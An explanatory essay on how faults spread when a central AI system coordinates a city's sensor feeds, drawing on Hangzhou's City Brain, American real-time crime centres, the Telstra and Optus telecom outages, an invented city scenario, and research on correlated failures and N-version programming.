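# How failures spread when one AI system coordinates a city's sensors

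## What does it mean for one AI system to coordinate a city's sensors?

Cities gather information about their streets through many separate systems, such as traffic cameras, detectors in the road surface, licence-plate readers, acoustic gunfire sensors and the emergency phone line. Traditionally, each one served the department that bought it. Over the past two decades, city governments have begun to connect them to shared platforms, and some now add artificial intelligence that processes the combined data and proposes or triggers a response. A *feed* is the stream of data that one sensing system sends to a *coordinator*, a central AI system that combines many feeds and recommends or orders responses.

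The appeal of using one system is speed. If the system that handles an ambulance call can also change the traffic lights, it can turn them green for the ambulance. But mistakes in the call then affect the lights too. A wrong address that would once have misled only one crew can now also change the lights along the wrong road. A *cascade* is a chain in which one failure causes the next. The *reach* of a fault is the number of services or people it affects.

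### One crash, five layers

If two cars collide at a junction with traffic lights, information about the collision passes through five layers before the system changes anything in the street: sensing, the data network, fusion, decision and action.

The devices do the sensing. After a crash, a camera above the junction records two cars standing at an odd angle, detectors in the road register no passing traffic, a driver phones for help, and perhaps a gunshot sensor two streets away picks up the bang. The devices record only light, metal and sound, which software turns into readings such as "stationary vehicle, lane two". A reading can be wrong because there is rain on the lens, or because someone has supplied a *false input* (also called a spoofed input), which is data made to look like a real reading. A *compromised component* is a device, account or program that an unauthorised person controls.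 A camera that films a convincing fake has received a false input, but it is not compromised, because it still works properly and the city still controls it.

The data network carries the readings to the coordinator over cables, radio links and routers (the machines that direct data between networks), and servers stamp each reading with a time and a place. City officials do not always know this layer well. When Maria Sumnicht joined New York City's new Cyber Command in 2018, more than 60 agencies had spent years attaching devices to municipal networks and nobody knew how many devices there were, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *How Technology, Collaboration and Public-Private Partnerships Are Transforming Urban Security*. If every feed runs through one router, that router is a *single point of failure*, a component whose loss stops every service that depends on it. It is harder to spot a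 *common-mode failure*, in which several components fail together because they share a cause, such as a clock, a network or a model. If the clock that stamps the feeds runs four minutes slow, every camera and detector will put a crash at the wrong time, even though the devices themselves are working properly. Designers can give each device a *local default*, the safe behaviour it falls back on when it loses contact with the centre. For a traffic light, that might be a fixed timetable.

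*Fusion* means combining several feeds into one estimate of what is happening. Cities want it because agreement between feeds counts as evidence. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the odds of a crash at this junction in any given minute are 1 to 9,999. The camera software is 500 times more likely to raise an alarm when there is a crash than when there is none, and the road detectors are 100 times more likely to register stopped traffic. The camera alarm alone multiplies the odds by 500, to roughly 1 to 20, or a probability of 5 per cent. With the detectors as well, the odds become 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. This multiplication is valid only if the camera and the detectors go wrong independently of each other. When one cause makes both go wrong, the detectors add little evidence to the camera's, and the true probability is far below 83 per cent.

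Then somebody, or something, has to make a decision: police or an ambulance or both, a drone, a longer green light on the diversion, a warning to drivers. Software can choose by a fixed rule, by an optimisation routine that minimises total waiting time, or with a trained model. (A language model that directs other AI agents brings difficulties of its own.)

In the action stage, traffic lights change, crews set off and messages go out to people's phones. These actions affect later sensor readings, since diverted traffic alters what the detectors measure a minute later. *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a report on Chinese cities for the UN's settlements agency, therefore describes a "perceive-cognize-decide-act-feedback loop".

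### Showing, recommending, acting

A coordinator can have one of three degrees of authority. It may show information and leave people to decide and act, recommend an action that a person accepts or refuses, or act by itself.

In Hangzhou, the eastern Chinese city that built a system called City Brain, the software alerted police to a possible crash, and people judged whether it was real and what to do about it. In *Technology & Sustainability* (2019), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, a traffic officer described the video alert. Officers checked it, found that three cars had collided and sent police. A police official said such alerts usually came after about a minute, and after 20 seconds in the fastest cases.

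The system in Fairfax County, Virginia, is close to the line between showing information and recommending action. Its software transcribes 911 calls as they happen, picks out incidents that qualify under the county's dispatch protocols and notifies crime-centre staff, according to the Fairfax County Police Department's *Real Time Crime Center Expands AI Powered Emergency Response Capabilities* (2026). Staff can have a drone in the air while the dispatcher is still gathering details, but dispatchers make the dispatch decisions.

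Judging by public accounts, AI systems most often act on their own when they control traffic signals. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) reports that an AI agent in Beijing's Haidian district lengthens green lights by one to 15 seconds during congestion at 19 junctions. The article appeared in a state newspaper and also praises the company that makes the agent. If 15 seconds is a hard limit, a wrong reading can at worst make some drivers wait 15 seconds longer in one cycle.

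These degrees apply to each task separately. The same platform can act on signals, recommend an ambulance and only show a suspicious vehicle, so there is no single answer to whether the AI runs a given city.

A person with the authority to refuse also needs time to do so. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which dealt with nuclear plants, chemical works and aviation, the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled when its steps cannot wait, run in a fixed order and leave little slack for improvisation. In a city, *tight coupling* means a design in which one step follows another so fast that there is little time to notice and correct an error. Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in tightly coupled systems that are complex enough for small failures to combine in unforeseen ways, though other researchers dispute this.

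SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drone as First Responder Inside Omaha PD's Real-World Integration* describes how the company's gunshot detection system works. Microphones pick up a bang, software locates it, and a human reviewer decides whether it was a gun, which the company says takes about a minute. Command staff, dispatchers, crime centres and patrol officers then all receive the alert at once. The review is a deliberate pause, but if the reviewer is wrong, all four groups receive the same wrong alert, and their agreement is no evidence that it is right. In Montevideo, the authorities have linked citywide gunshot detection directly to automated drone dispatch, the trade site DroneDJ (2026) reported, and Uruguay's interior ministry hopes other Latin American agencies will do the same. The link speeds up the response but leaves less time for a person to notice a mistake.

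### Hangzhou and other Chinese cities

Hangzhou began City Brain in 2016, using technology from the internet company Alibaba, to relieve traffic jams. By 2020 it covered 11 areas of city business, including health care, and it "commands traffic lights to turn green or red" based on live road conditions, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020). Signal control is the clearest example of what City Brain does without a person.

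City Brain collects data from much more of the city than it controls. Wang and colleagues report that the central system uses data from more than 50 departments, that the city has built over 10 AI agents, and that the average time police take to attend and resolve an accident fell from about 20 minutes to under 5. Jian Wang, the lead author, founded Alibaba Cloud and helped to launch City Brain, and Hangzhou's data bureau contributed to the case studies. The figures may well be right, but everyone who produced them had a stake in the project.

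City Brain 3.0 is Hangzhou's current version, or possibly its next one, since accounts differ on whether it has launched. The municipal government's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) reports that the city launched the system on 31 March 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. Zhu, writing in a Hangzhou newspaper at about the same time, reports that the city announced "plans to develop" it. Zhu describes the aim as an "urban intelligent entity", meaning a system that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts unprompted. Zhu's examples are an assistant for people with sleep problems that handles 17,000 consultations a day and another that answers questions for the civil affairs bureau. The city adds a virtual police officer for household registration queries and a monitor that has issued 2,434 risk alerts on geological surveys.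 These examples fall well short of Zhu's definition, as they only provide advice or information. Neither account says whether the system can send police or ambulances without a person.

Shanghai has integrated its systems at least as much. Wang and colleagues count 185 systems and 730 applications from 50 departments in its operations centre. Where the city has specified the AI's authority, that authority is narrow. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) describes an AI system that adjusts signal phases and a separate function that sends police more than 50 alerts a day about traffic anomalies, leaving the response to them. In the government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026), police credited a congestion model at 360 junctions with a 12.9 per cent rise in average speeds, but they are the only source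 for that figure.

*Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)*, an account from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, is more open about its system's limits. The traffic signals in Beijing's Tongzhou district adapt junction by junction off-peak, are managed as a whole area at rush hour, and run co-ordinated "green waves" in between. The remaining weaknesses are the completeness and accuracy of the data and the response to exceptional conditions. A rush-hour crash involves both, since it is an exceptional condition that also tends to make the data less complete and accurate.

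In *住房城乡建设部等9部门关于实施“人工智能+城市治理”行动的意见* (2026), China's Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development and eight other ministries and agencies tell local authorities to connect sensor data to a city "intelligent hub", build platforms for unified dispatch, and have a set of advanced "urban governance agents" by 2030. They also call for security assessments of the models and for emergency-response mechanisms, but set no explicit rule on when a person must approve an agent's actions. According to Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026), officials want the big city clusters to go first, including the Yangtze River Delta, where Shanghai and Hangzhou lie.

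### American real-time crime centres

In the United States, sensor feeds have been combined mostly inside police departments, in units called real-time crime centres that watch live feeds and pass what they find to officers. New York opened the first in 2005, and the feeds now include fixed cameras, plate readers, body cameras and drones, and sometimes gunshot detection and dispatch software, according to the police news site Police1. By November 2025 there were 242 centres, according to a database of police surveillance technology cited by the local newspaper Sentinel Colorado.

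Much of what vendors call fusion in these centres is the display of several feeds together. The Ouachita Parish Sheriff's Office (2026), in Louisiana, announced a centre that "fuses" video from drones, body cameras and patrol cars with plate readers into a single operating picture. As described, the software puts the feeds in one place and a deputy works out what is happening. Analysts in Aurora, Colorado, also interpreted the feeds themselves when they investigated a fatal hit-and-run that had no witnesses. They searched camera footage, noticed a car that was intact in one place and damaged in another, followed it through plate readers and alerted patrols, who made an arrest within five hours.

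Staff numbers limit how much of a city's sensor network people can monitor. In Irvine, California, a team of four (two crime specialists, an analyst and a drone operator) covers more than 1,000 camera feeds, Barragan reported for the Orange County Register. That is over 250 feeds each, so in practice they look where a call or an alert directs them. New York's dispatch system can select the cameras automatically. When someone phones in a shooting, it can bring up the nearest cameras and rewind their footage 15 to 20 seconds, SecurityInfoWatch reports, and the dispatcher then takes over.

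Drones are the part of American systems that comes closest to acting alone, and official statements about them need the most careful reading. The Aurora Police Department reported in *Aurora Police Announce Full Launch of Real Time Information Center* (2025) that it had six drones under contract and that deployment was automated "in many instances". At the same launch, Sentinel Colorado found one drone on the headquarters roof, an officer who changed its batteries by hand, and self-launching docks that were still only planned. The City of Scottsdale, Arizona, calls its platform "decision support" in *Scottsdale Police Department program recognized for innovation in public safety technology*, and promises that cameras, analytics and drones switch on only after a verified incident, a 911 call or a "specific event trigger". That trigger could be nearly anything, including another sensor, which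 weakens the promise.

Even so, police drones are fairly clearly moving toward autonomous flight. Federal regulators granted 976 waivers for drone-as-first-responder programmes between 2018 and April 2025, and more than that in the next ten months, according to the digital-rights group EFF. EFF, which opposes much police surveillance, interprets the surge as a move from human pilots to AI-based autonomous flight. However, a waiver only gives permission, so these counts don't show how departments actually fly their drones.

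### The agentic city

Data-Smart's *The Agentic City*, from a programme at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes using AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) to help residents and staff with permits, route service requests between agencies and guide people through long procedures. Public employees would remain and have more time for hard cases. Routing is the closest the agents come to acting on their own, and misrouting a request for a kerb repair would usually do far less harm than misrouting an ambulance.

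In Data-Smart's *From Asphalt to Algorithms*, Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis who directs the programme, argues for treating transport, energy, safety and social services as a "system of systems". Under common standards, each tool's output would become the next agency's input. Goldsmith wants departments to share insights this way, but errors would spread between them in the same way. The city would own the common foundation and could replace one vendor's tool without rebuilding the rest, which is a safeguard of a sort.

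### Evidence without an example

None of the cities covered here has given one AI system authority over most of its services. Hangzhou and Shanghai come closest in the breadth of their data, but the powers they have described publicly are limited to signal timing, alerts and advice. Wang and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the idea, describe three phases: single-purpose systems, then shared ones, and finally citywide "City Intelligence".

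Evidence about how such a coordinator would fail therefore has to come from systems that each share one feature with it. Some emergency services depend on a shared network or a single router, and official inquiries have traced what happened when these broke. Some machines combine sensor data automatically, and researchers have tested how false inputs affect them. Since 2025, researchers have also run experiments on AI agents that cooperate and pass along each other's errors.

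Each of these systems only partly resembles a city's coordinator. A telephone network spreads faults widely but makes no decisions about ambulances. A machine that fuses its own sensors does make decisions, but it usually has one owner and one job, while a city has 50 departments. The AI agents in experiments mostly exchange text, and no one in traffic depends on the result. How much we can learn about a city's coordinator from a failure in one of these systems depends on whether a feature the two share caused the failure.

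## How can a fault in one system reach the others?

Faults spread through dependencies, and a city's systems have many of these before an AI coordinates its sensors. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the dependencies between infrastructures into four classes, which researchers still treat as the basic set. Penn State World Campus reprints the definitions, with everyday examples, for a course on health-care systems.

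A dependence is *physical* when one system needs the material output of another, as a power station needs the coal that a railway delivers. It is *cyber* when one system needs information that another transmits. It is *geographic* when a single local event can disturb both systems because they are close together. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, an explosion there could cut the power, the data link and the road at once, even though traffic on the bridge affects neither line. *Logical* dependence covers every other mechanism, most often human decisions. For example, when petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the highways clog.

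One set of traffic lights can have all four kinds of dependency. It needs electricity and timing data, its cable may share a duct with the phone lines, and the queues at the lights depend on whether drivers follow a diversion announced on the radio.

A coordinator mainly adds cyber dependences, but it also makes some one-way dependences mutual. For example, traffic affects a road detector's count of cars, but the count doesn't affect traffic until a coordinator uses it to change the lights.

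Researchers understand logical dependencies least. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, criticized analysts for putting them in a catch-all category of "human factors" and rarely assessing them. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, still found too little work on how to apply or measure them. A city that maps its dependencies will therefore probably record physical connections, such as cables, better than those that run through people.

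### Five paths

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of systems in which software controls physical machinery, defines a fault as a deviation in a signal, an error as the resulting deviation in the system's estimate, and a failure as the breach of a safety requirement. A fault in one city system usually reaches the others as an error, and the equipment that passes the error on may have no fault itself.

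A fault spreads most directly when a bad reading enters the coordinator's shared picture of the city. Suppose a road detector sticks and registers a stationary car all day. In a city with separate systems, the traffic department sees a false queue, and its engineers may know that this detector often sticks. A coordinator turns the reading into the statement "queue on Mill Street", which ambulance routing, bus information and public alerts all use without any warning that the detector may be faulty. In *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) argue that errors are more likely to spread up from lower layers, such as data, to the decisions above them than to spread down. They base this on the upper layers' reliance on the lower ones, not on a count of incidents.

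Several systems can also go wrong together because a service beneath all of them fails, such as power, the data network or time. Australia had a severe case on 8 July 2026. Telstra, the country's largest telecoms company, replaced a piece of timing equipment in Melbourne at night. According to Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), which Telstra commissioned, a GPS card in the equipment reset when it came back on and began sending out a date in 2006. GPS satellites number the weeks from 0 to 1,023 and then start again, and the card lacked an update that would have told it which round of counting it was in. (New York's municipal wireless network had failed over the same counter in April 2019, as the City of New York's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019) records.)

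The wrong date spread through the mobile network and beyond it. Jose and Jino (2026), in *Telstra outage in Australia disrupts trains and payments*, reported that regional trains stopped, card payments failed and taxi drivers lost fares, with no sign of an attack. The outage also interfered with the backup for the radio on Victoria's regional trains, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Victoria Expects More Than Compensation From Telstra* (2026). Newell and Rolfe's *Telstra outage* reported that more than 600 calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, failed to connect.

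A wrong decision can also travel from the centre out to many devices. If an engineer mistypes a signal timing in a central plan, the mistake disrupts every junction that follows the plan, rather than just one. Shanghai's congestion model covers 360 junctions. A technician who inspects the devices will find nothing wrong, because they are all doing what the centre ordered. *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche, 2008) describes the equivalent in power grids. A hidden fault in the control system can disconnect working lines and power stations, which weakens the grid, and enough of these needless disconnections can lead to a blackout.

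A coordinator's mistaken action can also change what the sensors measure next, leading to further errors. If a coordinator wrongly diverts cars on to a narrow street, the street fills, its detectors correctly register a jam, and the coordinator diverts cars again. The outcome depends on how large each new error is compared with the one before. If each is half the size of the last, the total levels off at twice the original error. If each is 1.1 times the size of the last, the latest error after ten rounds is about 2.6 times the original, and still growing.

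Telstra's clocks contained a similar loop. After an upgrade in 2020, its time servers could take the time from any available source, including machines that had got the time from them. Technology Audit Partners call this a timing loop, in which sources that look independent are confirming one another. When the Melbourne server's date switched to 2006, other servers picked up the date and passed it round. Once most of the available sources gave the year as 2006, phone-network equipment that relied on a majority accepted it.

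The remaining path is through people, who repeat messages that leave the system. This is a logical dependence in Rinaldi's sense. An operator can correct a database entry in seconds, but nobody can recall a message that thousands of people have already read and passed on. At 7:19 on the morning of the Telstra outage, the University of Queensland told staff and students on its status page, *Telstra Service Disruption Affecting Mobile Coverage* (2026), that Triple Zero "is not affected", although some emergency calls were failing at the time. More than three hours later, South Australia Police warned in *Telstra outage* (2026) that the disruption might include calls to Triple Zero.

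### A slow clock in Port Alder

Port Alder is an invented city, as are all its numbers. A single time server sets the clocks in its traffic signals, road detectors and police cameras. Patrol cars, ambulances and fire engines get the correct time from the mobile network. One morning a technician replaces the server's power supply, and the server restarts with its clock four minutes slow. It still responds to every request, so no alarm sounds.

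Before Port Alder had a coordinator, this fault would have done limited damage. The signals on Harbour Road run on a 90-second cycle, and the state's signals further along keep step with them so that a group of cars can meet one green light after another. According to *Coordinated Operation*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), authorities that coordinate their signals by synchronised clocks alone need no agreement with each other. Four minutes is two full cycles plus 60 seconds, so the city's lights would have been 60 seconds out of step with the state's, and drivers leaving town would have met a red light. (On an 80-second cycle, four minutes would be exactly three cycles and the lights would still match.) Police footage would also have been wrong, and a detective who asked for 08:10 would have got pictures filmed at 08:14. Ambulances would have been unaffected, because dispatchers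 used their own clock and map and what crews told them over the radio.

The coordinator marks each road "open" or "blocked". When two reports disagree, it keeps the one with the later time stamp, which is sensible as long as the clocks agree. At 08:05 a patrol officer moves a broken-down van off Harbour Bridge and marks the bridge open. At 08:06 two cars collide there. The detectors register the stopped traffic at once, but their clocks are four minutes slow, so they stamp it 08:02. That is earlier than the officer's report, so the coordinator keeps the bridge marked "open". It discards every reading that shows the jam until 08:09, when the detectors' stamps catch up with the officer's report. Bulusu warns that disagreeing clocks can lead different parts of a system to incompatible decisions.

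At 08:07 a man across the river has chest pains. The coordinator has not yet registered that a crash has blocked Harbour Bridge, so it sends an ambulance that way, turns the lights on the approach green and issues an alert that the bridge has reopened. Drivers see the alert and head for the bridge, and a radio presenter reads the alert out. At 08:09 the coordinator marks the bridge blocked, but the presenter is still telling people to use it, and the ambulance is in the queue with cars behind it. Because the alert has made the queue longer, the coordinator diverts more traffic than the crash alone would have required, and the next bridge fills up.

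The clock did not cause the collision, so this is what Laprie and colleagues call an escalating failure, in which a failure in one system makes an independent failure in another worse or slower to repair.

These are the links along which the clock fault can travel. Three existed before the coordinator:

- The time server sets the clocks of the traffic signals.
- The time server sets the clocks of the road detectors.
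- The time server sets the clocks that stamp the camera records.

The coordinator adds six:

- Road detectors send it readings, which can change a road's status.
- Cameras send it footage, which staff can view but which does not change a road's status.
- It adjusts the traffic signals.
- It chooses ambulance routes.
- It chooses routes for fire engines.
- It issues public alerts.

Of five services (traffic signals, camera records, ambulance routing, fire routing and public alerts), the fault reaches two without the coordinator and all five with it. The most important added link carries the detectors' readings to the coordinator. Removing it cuts the count from five to two, the same as without the coordinator. Removing only the link to ambulance routing, fire routing or alerts still leaves four services affected. Removing the coordinator's link to the signals changes nothing, because the signals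 get the wrong time directly from the server, and removing the camera link changes nothing either.

The city would not want to cut this link, since live traffic readings are a large part of what it bought the coordinator for. The link is also a good place to catch the fault. If readings arrive within a second or so of being taken but carry stamps four minutes old, a clock is clearly wrong. Before Port Alder had a coordinator, no system held readings from both sets of clocks. A coordinator can therefore give a city a better chance of noticing such a fault, provided someone has programmed it to compare the two sets.

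The number of services affected is also a crude measure of harm. Ambulance routes over the bridge are wrong for three minutes, but wrong timestamps on police footage may surface months later in court. How far the fault spreads also depends on how the coordinator ranks reports. If it had ranked them by arrival time and ignored the timestamps, the fault would never have reached the ambulance, but reports that arrived late would have caused other errors.

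### Silent errors and visible outages

Suppose instead that Port Alder's time server had stopped working. The signals, detectors and cameras would have kept running on their own internal clocks, which might drift by a second a day. At that rate, they would take eight months to become as inaccurate as the slow server made them in one morning. Meanwhile, someone would see on a screen that the server was missing.

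Laprie and colleagues distinguish failures that a system signals from failures that it masks. Masked failures leave hidden errors, which can be passive or active. A passive error leaves operators unaware of trouble elsewhere. In the North American blackout of August 2003, failed monitoring software kept operators from containing a problem with power lines before it spread across the grid. An active error triggers unnecessary changes that nobody notices, as when Port Alder's slow clock led the coordinator to send traffic to a blocked bridge.

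A silent error can travel further than an outage because the systems that receive it keep working. When data stops arriving, a well-designed device switches to its local default and a person starts looking for the cause. Wrong data in the right format triggers neither response, so each system uses it, and some pass it on. At Telstra, the wrong date went out from 2:50 a.m., but the problem wasn't widely visible to the company until 4:20. Technology Audit Partners found that alarms from the timing equipment did not appear in the standard monitoring tools, and that a few people checked them during business hours. The two engineers who knew the equipment best were by then on a compulsory rest break. If the Melbourne server had stayed down after the maintenance, the machines that relied on it would probably have taken the time from another source.

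Silent errors can also persist after their cause is gone. While the date was wrong, one Telstra system wrote it into the records for about 30,000 blocks of network addresses. Those records blocked access even where the network had spare capacity. Engineers had to work around them during the outage and remove them later.

Some outages also go unnoticed when nobody is expecting a signal, because a call that never arrives looks the same to the answering service as no emergency. In September 2025 a botched upgrade at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, stopped most emergency calls in the affected area for 13 hours and may have led to four deaths. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported from the official review that ordinary calls took another route, so the network looked healthy to most users. Only 150 of 605 attempts to call Triple Zero connected, according to TelSoc,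 an Australian telecommunications society. Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls under a government contract, told a parliamentary inquiry that its own systems had run normally throughout the outage. It learned of the failure from Optus's televised press conference, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

Operators can sometimes shut down a faulty system rather than let it send wrong data to others. In December 2025 a long power cut disrupted the time service at the Boulder campus of NIST, the American standards institute. NIST physicist Jeff Sherman told Michigan Public (2025) that the atomic clocks kept running on batteries, but some lost their connection to the equipment that measures and distributes the time. During the power cut, Sherman had emailed users, in a message posted as *NTP at NIST Boulder has lost power*, that he would try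 to switch off the affected servers "to avoid disseminating incorrect time". His *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025) put the largest error at about 5 microseconds, far too small to matter to an ambulance dispatcher. But Sherman could not have known that when he wrote the first message, and switching off the servers would have done little harm to users with a second source of time.

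Switching off is not always safer, though. An ambulance service can still send ambulances if its clock is four minutes slow, but may not be able to if its dispatch system has shut down. The size of the error also affects how soon someone notices it. Telstra found out about a date set twenty years in the past because equipment began to break in a little over an hour. A clock four minutes slow breaks nothing by itself, so it could stay wrong for weeks until someone compared it with another.

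## Why can many sensors be wrong at the same time?

Any group of sensors can agree on a wrong reading, as the Telstra servers did when they confirmed one another's wrong date. Agreement between feeds is weak evidence when they share a cause of error, as they often do in a city. Fog obscures the view of every camera on a street, and detectors from one maker run the same software, so one bug can affect them all.

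### What a hundred sensors are worth

Suppose a city installs 100 cheap air-quality sensors in one neighbourhood, where the true level of fine dust is the same throughout. Each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 10 units, so its readings are typically about 10 units too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the high readings mostly cancel the low ones, and the average of all 100 is typically off by only 1 unit (10 divided by the square root of 100).

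But cheap dust sensors tend to read high in damp air, because water droplets scatter light much as dust does. On a foggy morning many of them err in the same direction, and averaging can't cancel that. The correlation r measures how far the errors of any two sensors move together. It is 0 when one sensor's error gives no information about another's, and 1 when the two errors are always equal. The variance of the average of n sensors (its standard deviation squared) is then

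s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The variance of the summed errors contains n terms of s², one for each sensor, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing this by n² gives the formula above. Its first part, s²r, does not contain n, so adding sensors will not reduce it.

With r = 0.1 and 100 sensors, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, or about one ninth. The average of the 100 sensors is therefore about as accurate as the average of nine independent ones. It is typically off by 3.3 units, compared with 1 unit if all 100 were independent. The table gives the equivalent number of independent sensors for other cases.

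| Sensors installed | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.1 between two sensors' errors is also easy to overlook. One sensor's error accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance in the other's, so a plot of one against the other would look like a shapeless cloud.

The formula assumes that every pair of sensors has the same correlation, which real networks rarely do. Correlation can also change suddenly. The clocks in Port Alder's cameras and detectors might drift independently for years, with nothing in the measurements to suggest a shared fault, and then all be four minutes slow after a technician restarts the time server.

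### Shared faults and false alarms

To decide whether to raise an alarm, a coordinator usually counts how many sensors have triggered instead of averaging their readings. Reliability engineers can account for shared causes in such a count with a simple method called the *beta-factor model*, which came out of work on nuclear reactor safety in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each component's faults comes from causes that affect every component at once, such as a power surge or a bad software update, and that the rest affect one component at a time.

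Suppose a coordinator monitors ten sensors and raises an alarm when at least three trigger in the same hour. If each sensor has a 0.01 probability of triggering falsely in any hour, and the faults are independent, the probability that exactly three trigger falsely is 120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷, where 120 is the number of ways to choose three sensors from ten. Adding the small probability of four or more gives 0.000114 per hour, or about one false alarm a year.

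Now let β be 0.1, so that a tenth of each sensor's faults strike all ten sensors together. Each sensor still triggers falsely in one hour in 100, so a technician testing them one by one would find no difference. But in one hour in 1,000 all ten trigger at once, which always raises an alarm. Independent faults, which now trigger each sensor in nine hours in 1,000, add about 0.08 false alarms per 1,000 hours. The total is about 1.1 false alarms per 1,000 hours, or nine or ten a year, and shared faults cause more than 90 per cent of them.

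Requiring more sensors to agree barely helps. If the coordinator waits for four sensors instead of three, false alarms from independent faults become 57 times rarer, but with β at 0.1 the total number of false alarms falls by only 8 per cent. A rule requiring all ten to agree would still leave one false alarm in 1,000 hours, and it would miss many real events.

The model is crude, since a real shared cause may affect only three of the ten sensors. Later models allow for that but need more data. β is hard to measure because a network may run for years before its first shared fault. Engineers without figures of their own often assume a value between 1 and 10 per cent. In the example, even 1 per cent nearly doubles the number of false alarms.

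### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Using different components, for example by buying cameras from several makers or having separate teams write the software, may not stop them from failing together. Spare parts protect well against wear because physical parts tend to wear out at different times. Software fails because of mistakes in its design instead, and two teams can make the same mistake.

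In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions on the same input and takes the majority's answer as correct. Railway engineers in the Gothenburg area of Sweden used a related design for signal control, in which signals turned red if two programs disagreed. This design protects against a mistake in one program, but not against a mistake that both contain.

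In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program without discussing it with the others. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a "gold" program that had already gone through several million tests.

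The students' programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the average was about 700 failures in a million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Programs from both universities shared the same faults, so copying between classmates cannot explain them.

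Some programs failed together because their authors made the same simple mistake. The programs had to test whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and every input that made the second fail also made the first fail. But programs could also fail together because of different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in the same 27 programs and offered a model of how this happens, in which an input that needs an unusual calculation can expose a different flaw in each program.

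Voting still improved reliability. On average, the majority in a group of three programs failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed about once in a million.

### Why separate teams fail together

In 1985, David Eckhardt, a NASA researcher, and Larry Lee offered an explanation for why programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact. Some inputs are harder than others. The difficulty d of an input is the share of all the programs competent people might write that would fail on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability d². Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of d², which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Unless every input is equally hard, this probability is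 higher than it would be if the programs failed independently.

Suppose all programs handle 99 inputs in 100 correctly, but a tenth of them fail on the remaining one. A single program then fails on an average of one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Because their failures fall on the same hard inputs, they both fail on one in 10,000, 100 times as often.

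Many sensors can be wrong at the same time when the same conditions are difficult for all of them. A foggy night, for example, is difficult for every camera, whoever made it. California's earthquake warning network has a similar problem with offshore earthquakes. About 70 per cent of its false and missed alerts come from the Mendocino Triple Junction, off the state's northern coast, according to the *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) from the state's emergency services office, Cal OES. The seismic stations are on land, so the waves from an offshore earthquake reach all of them late. Better stations in the same places would not remove the delay, so researchers are testing a 52-kilometre cable on the seabed of Monterey Bay as a different kind of sensor.

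Two kinds of sensor can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided the conditions that are hard for one are easy for the other. Fog can blind a camera but doesn't affect a wire loop under the road, and roadworks can cut the loop without affecting the camera. A camera and a road loop together are therefore usually better evidence than two cameras from different makers.

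### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. They argued that it had used a casual process, with classroom programmers and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

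In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected that the critics had counted identical faults, although a voting system breaks down if programs fail on the same input, even when their faults differ. They found no evidence that the six-program study had tested whether programs fail independently. A group led by Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, had already run 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence, as described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

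Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence. Neither side had run a controlled comparison, so it remained unclear whether a stricter process would make shared faults much rarer. Knight and Leveson's conclusion was also narrower than some critics suggested. They had tested one small program, and they concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

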